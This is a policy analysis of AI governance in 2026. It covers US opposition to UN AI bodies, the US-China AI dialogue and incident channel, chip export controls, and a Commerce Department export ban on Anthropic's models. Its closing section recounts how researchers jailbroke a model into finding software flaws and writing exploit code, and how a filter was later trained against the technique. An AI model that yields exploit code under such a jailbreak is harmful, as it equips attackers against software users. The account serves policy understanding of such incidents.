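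At first the United States let the UN's AI plans go through. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies by consensus: a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss how to govern AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the American delegate demanded a vote that morning on a different resolution, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it.

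A month later the United States objected openly. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," Kratsios told the Security Council on 24 September. The United States stayed away from the Dialogue's launch the next day. In a statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the US government called attempts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive", but predicted that AI would increase confidence in arms control agreements.

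When the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States this time asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the appointments 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee, not to the panel. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

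The same month, at the AI summit in New Delhi, Kratsios repeated that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI. The United States then endorsed the summit's declaration, along with 91 countries and organisations, including China. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) notes that the declaration refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks, and suggests that the administration may accept this kind of cooperation.

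US conduct since then fits that reading fairly well. The administration is leaving several international bodies and the UN climate convention. At least one of those bodies has worked on AI. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and the American withdrawal takes effect at the end of December 2026. But the United States sent an official from Kratsios's office to the Dialogue's first session, in Geneva in July 2026, where she spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

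In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*. The administration was nonetheless discussing with other countries how to coordinate against cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, though Helberg said it had not yet decided on an approach.

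Later that month the State Department hosted the second summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Its declaration, also non-binding, now has 24 signatories. In a separate statement, 34 nations joined the United States in favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. The administration will evidently work with many countries at once when it sets the agenda.

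Trump has used harsher language than Helberg. In his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, he called international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme". According to Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, had just urged binding safety measures for advanced AI, and neither the United States nor China supported them. Trump objects to foreign control, but not to state power in general. Earlier that month he had written that his administration already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and he was about to discuss AI with President Xi.

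### The administration's case

Kratsios gave the fullest version of the argument in New Delhi, where he described international efforts on AI as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". In his view, a country gains nothing by joining an agreement that has no force, while a binding one moves decisions away from the people who will live with them. He said AI governance "must be local" because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He wants rules for specific uses and sectors, made by updating existing law, so that companies can predict them.

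He also thinks a global body would regulate the wrong things. He believes a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and shuts poorer countries out of the AI economy. He cites nuclear power as a warning because he thinks fear kept the world from realising its potential for decades. He adds that centralised control, even in the name of safety, makes it easier for governments to use AI for tyranny.

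The UN's record supports the complaint that global institutions are slow. A UN advisory body recommended the scientific panel in September 2024, and the panel presented its first report 22 months later, in July 2026. That report estimates that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it doubled three to five times between the recommendation and the report. The panel only summarises research, and negotiating binding limits would presumably take longer.

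The worry about rivals also has some basis. At the 2025 Security Council debate, Chinese vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", a clear reference to American export controls. He wanted norms and standards to come from international consensus, which CSIS thinks would dilute American influence. In the General Assembly, the United States has one of 193 votes, and China usually speaks alongside the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries.

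American companies would also bear most of the cost of any limit on large training runs. The UN panel found that the United States accounts for about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China for about 15 percent. Kratsios said in February that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. A government that believes it is ahead in AI has little reason to let other countries decide how fast the technology develops.

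The administration instead offers an AI exports programme, under which other countries buy American chips, cloud services and models and run them under their own control. These exports could spread American standards without negotiation. Klein, an official from Kratsios's office quoted by MeriTalk, argues that technology built in the United States comes under American sector-specific rules, and that selling it abroad could encourage allies to regulate in a similar way.

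### The best replies

The argument is strongest against a powerful world regulator, which the UN has not set up. The scientific panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined even to make policy recommendations, because they thought that would politicise the evidence. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The administration could reasonably answer that such bodies tend to grow, since the UN report that first proposed the panel and the Dialogue also called for the Dialogue to work towards a multilateral governance framework. But that is a reason to take part and resist their expansion, as the United States did in climate negotiations in the 1990s.

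Staying away also does little to limit Chinese influence. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, expects China to gain influence in international organisations as the United States steps back, though he adds that the organisations themselves may come to matter less. If they do, the administration loses little by its absence and has less to fear from Chinese influence in those bodies, which was one of its main reasons for opposing them.

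Kratsios's preference for local rules suits some problems, such as AI in schools or hospitals, much better than others. A cyberattack or an escaped model can cross borders, and no local regulator can deal with a source abroad. Spain's delegate told the General Assembly that AI creates an interdependence that "demands governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". Axios (2025) observed that if a disaster does come, the United States may be outside whatever agreements exist for handling it. Helberg comes close to conceding that local rules are not enough when he lists AI's real-world harms.

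Some of the companies the policy is supposed to protect disagree with it. The day after Trump's speech, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were due to brief the Security Council, and Altman planned to stress international cooperation. Microsoft and Meta had joined the Dialogue's launch in 2025. Companies have their own motives for attending such events, including reputation and sales, and Meta used the launch to praise the Action Plan. Still, the claim that global talks threaten American industry is weaker when parts of that industry ask for them.

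Exporting standards also requires customers who trust the supplier. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a closed meeting of officials and experts in July. Speakers there reported that many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance about access to American models after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Several firms were already turning to Chinese models where American ones were less available or affordable. Buyers do not have the sovereignty that Kratsios promised in New Delhi if Washington can order their access cut off.

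### What other governments are building

China has moved furthest in setting up a new forum. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), Xinhua, China's state news agency, describes WAICO as an independent body based in Shanghai that will promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xi Jinping presented it as a response to the call of the Global South, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing.

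Xinhua's account of the agreement mentions no limits on what AI developers may do. Speakers at the July meeting noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and described the launch as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. Some suggested that China's real contribution to poorer countries has been the models it releases for anyone to download. WAICO so far consists mostly of a headquarters and a list of members, but it could still become important if it trains officials and sets technical standards in countries that have few alternatives.

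Britain is trying to include both powers. In his first speech to the General Assembly, hours after Trump's, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a single set of global principles and standards for AI. Stan (2026) reports in *'Rise to this moment'* that Burnham also announced an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure. The two governments can evidently cooperate on security while disagreeing about global rules.

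On 30 November, Burnham said his proposed "Manchester Compact" would call for humans to be able to intervene in advanced AI systems, for incident reporting and for independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The leaders' summit in Manchester is about a year later, on 27 and 28 November 2027. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and the short timetable among the obstacles.

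G20 leaders normally adopt texts by consensus, which in practice gives Trump a veto. Most of the other members got around this in November 2025 by issuing a declaration in Johannesburg while the United States boycotted the summit. An AI compact adopted this way would be easier to reach, but it would leave out the United States, the country whose participation matters most.

### What these efforts can bind without Washington

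Governments outside the United States have some power over American developers because they can regulate what companies sell on their territory. When the EU ratified the Council of Europe convention, it declared that it would apply the principles to companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the Union. An American company that wants European customers has to comply with the AI Act.

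European regulators' power over AI developers is weaker before a sale. They can demand documents as a condition of market access, but they cannot send inspectors into a data centre in Texas, and they have little power over a model that a company trains and uses only internally. A developer that finds the conditions too burdensome can also keep its product out of Europe. Helberg told an audience in Brussels in April that European regulation was already pushing American companies away.

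If every country except the United States adopted a cap on AI training and kept to it, the cap would cover about a quarter of the computing power in the UN panel's list of the 500 largest AI supercomputers. If China also stayed out, it would cover about a tenth. China would have little reason to accept limits that didn't apply to American companies. The US Senate raised the same objection in 1997, when it refused to consider emissions limits that exempted China. Other countries could in theory put pressure on the United States by restricting its hardware supply, since American developers depend on chips from Taiwan and on Dutch machines for making them. But such a confrontation is unlikely, because the Netherlands has joined Pax Silica and Taiwan has endorsed its principles.

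Multilateral efforts without the United States are more useful for work that does not require control over AI developers, such as gathering evidence, agreeing on what counts as an AI incident, and drafting texts that the United States could join later. For example, the American signature on the Council of Europe convention still stands, so a later president could seek ratification without new negotiations.

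The Manchester Compact might come sooner, because if it takes the usual form of a G20 text, it will be a political commitment that Trump could make alone. He has already accepted one such text in New Delhi, and incident reporting is close to the coordination on cyberattacks that Helberg described. The obstacle is whether the president is willing to make the commitment. A compact would also be as easy to abandon as to make, and companies would have to undergo independent safety checks only where domestic law required them. Britain itself has decided to seek the international agreement before introducing its own AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

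## The talks between the United States and China in 2026

An agreement to limit frontier AI would have to include both the United States and China, which together hold about 90 percent of the computing power on the UN panel's list of the largest AI supercomputers. Their governments first held official talks on AI in 2024, and in 2026 their presidents met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. So far the two countries have promised to hold a dialogue and to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither promise is legally binding.

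### The first attempt, in 2024

The first official meeting on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Chinese side came from the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania. In Lima that November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political commitment, and neither country had a way to verify the other's compliance. In June 2026 it was still the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI.

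The Geneva channel ended with the change of president in January 2025, as did the State Department post whose holder had helped lead it. Asia Society mainly blames the channel's staffing by generalist diplomats and White House staff, without any institution that understood frontier models or had authority over them. A simpler explanation is that the new president had little interest in his predecessor's project. But the staffing may have made some difference, since the government's AI Safety Institute, a technical body in the Commerce Department, survived the same transition. It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and tests frontier models under voluntary arrangements with their developers.

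### What each government announced

After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China listed a new government-to-government dialogue on AI among the results. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May opens with an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and promotes deals for "American Workers, Farmers, and Industry". A month later, Washington had still issued no matching statement about the dialogue. American and Chinese specialists had doubts about it, and the introduction to their comments in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* refers to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

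The first session took place in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the session the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, Global Times, 2026).

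Trump publicly opposed going further. On the morning of the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China felt the same way, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). Hours later, Xi stood next to him and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control".

Both governments published written results on 26 September, and the two versions agree on the main points. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House text, which announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same two results in almost the same words. The White House also announced that both countries would use the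 term "super intelligence", but the Chinese announcement uses "artificial intelligence" throughout.

Both governments also promised to work faster on crisis communications between their armed forces. China's Foreign Ministry said they would sign a memorandum of understanding on the subject but gave few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The two governments also disagree about the UN's role. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, whether the dialogue between the two countries was enough to govern AI worldwide. Guo answered that China was willing to continue the dialogue but wanted the UN to be the "main channel" (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). Six days earlier, in his speech at the UN, Trump had rejected international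 oversight of AI.

The accounts differ most on the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for ensuring that AI "always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions, the dialogue or the incident channel, and the only remarks it attributes to Trump concern Taiwan and relations in general. Trump told reporters that the two had agreed on the need for guardrails. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that he called them "joint" guardrails, while BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls them "minimum" guardrails. Neither article explains what the guardrails would be.

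Bessent went further in a television interview the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he said the agreement meant that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These are different promises. If a general ordered an attack and drones then chose their own targets, the attack would break the first promise but not the second. Being "involved" may also require less than being in control, which was the standard in Lima.

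*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that no written statement after the talks contained this agreement. For now, the evidence for it is the word of a treasury secretary, who does not command any forces. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither country has explained how the agreement would work. A commitment covering all military decisions would go far beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

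| Outcome | Who announced it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear decisions (Lima, 2024) | Both presidents | Political commitment |
| A new dialogue on AI (Beijing, May 2026) | China; the United States only in September | Political commitment |
| SI Dialogue and incident channel (Washington, September 2026) | Both governments | Political commitments |
| Memorandum on military crisis communications (Washington) | China, though both promised the work | Political commitment to sign a document |
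| Use of the term "super intelligence" (Washington) | United States | Political commitment according to the White House; China's text does not use the term |
| Leaving AI "exactly where it is" (Washington) | Trump | Remark, made in a social media post |
| AI always under human control (Washington and Shenzhen) | Xi | Spoken remark, included in China's official account of Shenzhen |
| Guardrails (Shenzhen) | Trump | Spoken remark |
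| Humans involved in military decisions (Shenzhen) | Bessent | Spoken remark |

Trump did not need a vote in Congress for any of this, and Congress may not learn much about it. The State Department may have nothing to report when each government publishes its own statement, and the military memorandum will be exempt from the reporting law if the Defense Department signs it on its own authority.

### The November round

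Under the September announcements, another session of the dialogue was due in November. On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later the talks were still due, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 24 November, five days after the summit, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?") still described the session as set for November.

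Neither government appears to have announced that a separate session took place, or published any result from one. The White House may consider its promise kept, because it had promised a "next exchange" by November, which the South Korean news agency Yonhap interpreted in September as the presidents' own meeting. China had announced a "round" of the dialogue, which is harder to equate with a brief discussion at a summit. Officials may also have met privately.

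Chinese officials had concrete plans for November. A person involved in the negotiations told 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a Chinese state-media account, that time had been very short in September, so the two countries would take up specific problems at the next session. The account's article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November AI dialogue will discuss"), lists three. It says the two governments should agree on a scale of AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. They should also decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a country that fails to report. Finally, it says China should take a full part in wider discussions of AI, along with more of the world's countries.

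Bessent's plans overlap with the first two items. In the Caixin commentary, Gilad Abiri proposes that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, which is close to Bessent's exchange on testing. The administration's hostility to multilateral governance is an obstacle to the third item.

The incident channel cannot do much until the two governments settle the second item. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough to report or what a notification would contain. In mid-November, EconoTimes found no public information about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The United States can also warn China only about incidents it learns of, and CAISI depends on companies' cooperation. The United States may hesitate, too, to report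 a dangerous flaw in an American model to a rival that could exploit it.

The day before the September summit, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested to the UN Security Council that countries first make small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's promises, and only then set up a global alert system. The United States and China have instead started with alerts. This is easier politically because an alert channel restricts nobody, but it gives neither country practice in checking on the other.

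California state senator Jerry McNerney suggested to Yuyuan Tantian that California could start cooperating with China while the federal government moves slowly. States sign non-binding memoranda with foreign governments, but the Constitution forbids them to make agreements with foreign powers without Congress's consent. California could therefore build contacts and trust but could not take the federal government's place.

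### The expertise-authority gap

Asia Society argues that, besides mistrust, the talks face a practical obstacle it calls the expertise-authority gap: few officials can both evaluate frontier models and act on what they find. A serious agreement would require testing models, making developers respond to the results, and negotiating with Beijing, but in Washington the people who can do these things work in different agencies.

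| Agency | Tests frontier models | Can compel developers | Negotiates with China on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Yes, if developers agree | No | No |
| Energy Department and its National Nuclear Security Administration | Yes, for nuclear and radiological risks | No | No |
| National Security Agency | For cyber capabilities, in a classified process still under construction | No | No |
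| Commerce Department's export control office | No | Yes, but only through its power over exports | Not in the lead |
| Treasury Department | No | No | Yes, in the lead |
| State Department | No | No | Led in 2024 with the White House; also handles arms control |

CAISI has the most experience, including arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI, but it cannot stop any of them from releasing a model. The Energy Department has worked with classified information for longer than CAISI has. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The National Security Agency has both expertise and influence, but an intelligence agency is unlikely to take part in early talks with China. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and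 Infrastructure Security Agency mainly defend networks.

The second column is nearly empty because Congress has never given an agency general power over the release of AI models. Asia Society describes such authority as "basically non-existent". The exception is export law, which was not written for judging whether a model is safe. The Commerce Department used it in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using an Anthropic model.

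The gap also has political causes. In April 2026, the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. CAISI would be an awkward negotiating partner for China anyway, because it evaluates Chinese models and American politicians use the results.

No agency could do all three jobs without a change in the law, or at least a clear order from the president to the other agencies. Even then, combining the jobs might be a mistake, because a testing body whose results affect trade negotiations would come under pressure to find what the negotiators want. The United States managed arms control with separate agencies for decades. Nuclear laboratories gave technical advice and diplomats negotiated. The government had a settled process for coordinating their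 work, which it lacks for AI.

China has a similar problem. Its Cyberspace Administration clears generative AI services before release, but concentrates on online content and data security. The Foreign Ministry represents China abroad, but lacks the technical staff to evaluate models and the rank to direct the security agencies. CAISI's nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes and does no testing itself, though some members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the American list of organisations subject to special export restrictions.

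Testing can make each country suspicious of the other. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it, and officials in Washington tend to hear this as a request for American technology. American companies work closely with CAISI and the nuclear laboratories, which makes them look to Beijing like part of the American security state.

Asia Society predicted in June that each government's choice of where to house the dialogue would show how it understood the problem. Three months later, both put it in their trade talks. Bessent is close to the president, and He Lifeng sits on the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, so the talks have political weight that the Geneva meeting lacked. But neither Bessent's department nor China's commerce ministry can evaluate an AI model, so the missing details of the incident channel are roughly what one would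 expect.

### A layered process instead of one treaty

Asia Society expects the talks to take at least one or two years and doubts that they will end in a single arms control treaty. Expert bodies would compare ways of testing models while diplomats and security officials supervised. The governments would then agree on narrow measures against dangers that both already recognise, starting with the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In the most optimistic case, they would go on to discuss loss of control and AI systems that improve themselves.

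This has advantages for an American president, because none of the early steps needs Senate approval and technical experts can make progress while their governments quarrel about other things. The two governments also share some concerns. China's AI safety framework, revised in September 2025, covers misuse for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear attacks as well as loss of control. Sharing safety methods does not require sharing models. For example, the American nuclear security agency and Anthropic built a tool to detect nuclear misuse, and an industry group is now passing the method to other developers.

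Cyberattacks look like a poor first subject for the talks, though. Asia Society includes them among the first subjects but concedes that they are especially sensitive after Chinese operations against American infrastructure. Bessent gave another reason in November, when he argued that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Biological and nuclear weapons are more promising, because both governments want to keep these capabilities away from terrorists and smaller states.

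The timetable is a more serious objection. At the pace the UN panel estimates, the length of software tasks AI agents can handle could double three to six times during a two-year process. A process that began in mid-2026 would also finish around the 2028 presidential election, and the next president could abandon the results, as happened to the Geneva channel. Technical agencies might maintain their contacts for a while, but only if the new president let them.

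A layered process could also become a substitute for binding limits. Comparing tests and exchanging warnings would help both governments understand the risks, but would not require any company to stop a dangerous training run. Supporters can answer that arms control usually begins with smaller steps and that no treaty with China is available now. That answer is persuasive for 2027, but less persuasive as a reason to expect binding limits later, because Congress would still have to grant each of the missing powers by statute.

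Asia Society may put too much weight on bureaucracy. Its briefing itself treats mistrust and rivalry as fundamental. In September, both governments announced the incident channel within about a week of Bessent proposing it, which suggests that agencies can move quickly when leaders want something. The governments have not since turned the channel into a working system. It is hard to tell whether the reason is weak institutions or weak interest, though a president who wanted the channel could quickly name someone to run it.

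### The quarrel over chips

Because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, it shares their agenda with export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods or technology abroad. Developers train frontier models on large numbers of advanced chips, mostly designed by the American company Nvidia, and the United States restricts sales of these chips to China. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) had already concluded from the May summit that Beijing wanted to hold off new tariffs and export controls.

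The president has wide authority over chip exports because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive branch decide which products need a licence and who gets one. In December 2025, Trump used this authority to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best China could buy, and that Trump had taken a "very firm line". Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while China tried to build its own supply, which Bessent thought was "probably many years behind".

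China is unlikely to accept limits on its AI industry in return for H200 chips, which it is already declining to buy. Nvidia's best chips would be a much stronger offer, but selling them would do more to reduce the American lead.

Chinese companies could also use advanced chips by renting them in data centres outside China. On 16 November, the Commerce Department restricted this with a rule that took effect three days later, on the day the presidents met. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* that the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times (2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects a year or more between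 its major models, twice the present gap, if it can no longer rent chips abroad at all.

Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the presidents left the chip dispute unresolved. Trump's officials have also disagreed about chip restrictions. Bessent had spoken publicly of his differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, but after the summit he played them down and said everyone was following the president's instructions. Spying allegations involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Chinese national had made the argument more heated. Bessent said the presidents did not discuss the allegations, but these make any relaxation of the controls harder to defend at home.

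Some members of Congress want to leave the president less discretion over chip exports. In 2025 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips, but the final bill left it out. Congress was again considering stricter chip controls for the defence bill in early December 2026, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). The headline suggests that legislators are reluctant to impose the controls against Trump's wishes.

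Congress could tighten chip controls over the president's objection by putting them in the defence bill, if enough members agreed. The president would have to accept the controls or veto the whole bill, and Congress overrode Trump's veto of the defence bill in January 2021, the only override of his first term. Members of both parties have supported tighter chip controls, so the Republican votes needed for an override are easier to imagine on this subject than on a general AI law.

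### What a president can offer China

If Congress wrote chip controls into law without exceptions, the president could no longer promise to relax them, which is the concession Beijing wants most. Beijing would then have less reason to accept limits on AI. A strict law can sometimes help a negotiator, who can truthfully tell the other side that Congress will not allow further concessions. But this works only if Congress leaves some way to reach a deal. For example, it could let the president ease the controls after certifying that China was keeping a verified agreement, much as the Senate tied New START to promises about nuclear modernisation.

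Supporters of strict controls have a good argument against trading chips for promises: China could break its promises at any time, and the United States could not take the chips back. Rented computing power would be safer to trade, since the United States could require the data centre's owner to cut off a customer if China broke the deal. The November rule could make such a bargain possible, because the Commerce Department can now grant or refuse licences. However, Chinese companies would have to trust Washington not to cut them off for other reasons, and the timing of the rule will not have increased that trust.

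China can also apply pressure. It restricted exports of rare earths in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and in September the White House was still trying to get shipments back to "appropriate levels". A president might therefore have to trade a concession on chips for minerals or a longer tariff truce, which would leave less to offer for an AI agreement. Trump and Xi are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with the tariff truce still unsettled.

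The president can now bargain over chips without Congress, and could also offer China information, test methods, warnings and perhaps more computing power. China would presumably expect the United States to accept any cap on training that China accepted, but no existing law clearly lets the president impose one on American developers. A promise to restrain them would need a new statute, or a much broader reading of the export laws than any court has approved.

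## The June 2026 order and the export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most capable AI models, and the company withdrew both worldwide that evening. Congress had passed no law on frontier models, and ten days earlier President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any power to license them. The controls lasted 18 days and are the best evidence so far of what a president can do to a frontier developer under existing statutes.

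### From Mythos to the executive order

In April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company considered it too dangerous for general release and let only the US government and a few dozen security vendors and technology companies test it, in a program called Project Glasswing. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Mythos reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades.

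This was awkward for an administration that had revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day and promised not to burden developers. Officials drafted a new order, but Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May because he disliked the text. He told reporters that America was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (PBS). The draft would have asked developers to submit models up to 90 days before release. After industry representatives argued that this would slow them down, the final version cut the period to 30 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

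Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the main decision to the director of the National Security Agency, who determines which systems count as "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Developers may then offer the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other "trusted partners", which officials and developers choose together. News reports often describe this as a review before public release, but the partners may get the model well before the public does.

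No company has to take part, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer covers only that section, and a later clause preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order provides no new money and that developers could leave gaps in the scheme by declining to join.

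### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to Glasswing partners for defensive work. The American and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank on European policy.

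Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, then found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, meaning to get it to do something its safeguards should block. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said that officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

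Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

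The ban applied to foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and it took effect at once. Americans were still allowed to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. To be sure of excluding every foreign national, it had to cut off all users, which it did within hours.

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) summarises both accounts. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, described the jailbreak as giving users a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen only a narrow jailbreak exposing minor, already known flaws. It later tested eight other models,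 including one of its smallest and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that all could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it is at least specific, and the government published no evidence against it.

### How access came back

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic 2026) describes how the company trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also leads to more refusals of harmless coding requests. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed named organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but gave no further detail (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). A third letter on 30 June ended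 the licence requirement for both models (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

The company also publicly promised to give officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, lend staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry. No statute required any of this. Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Paubox, an email security company. The department has no legal power to approve AI models as such.

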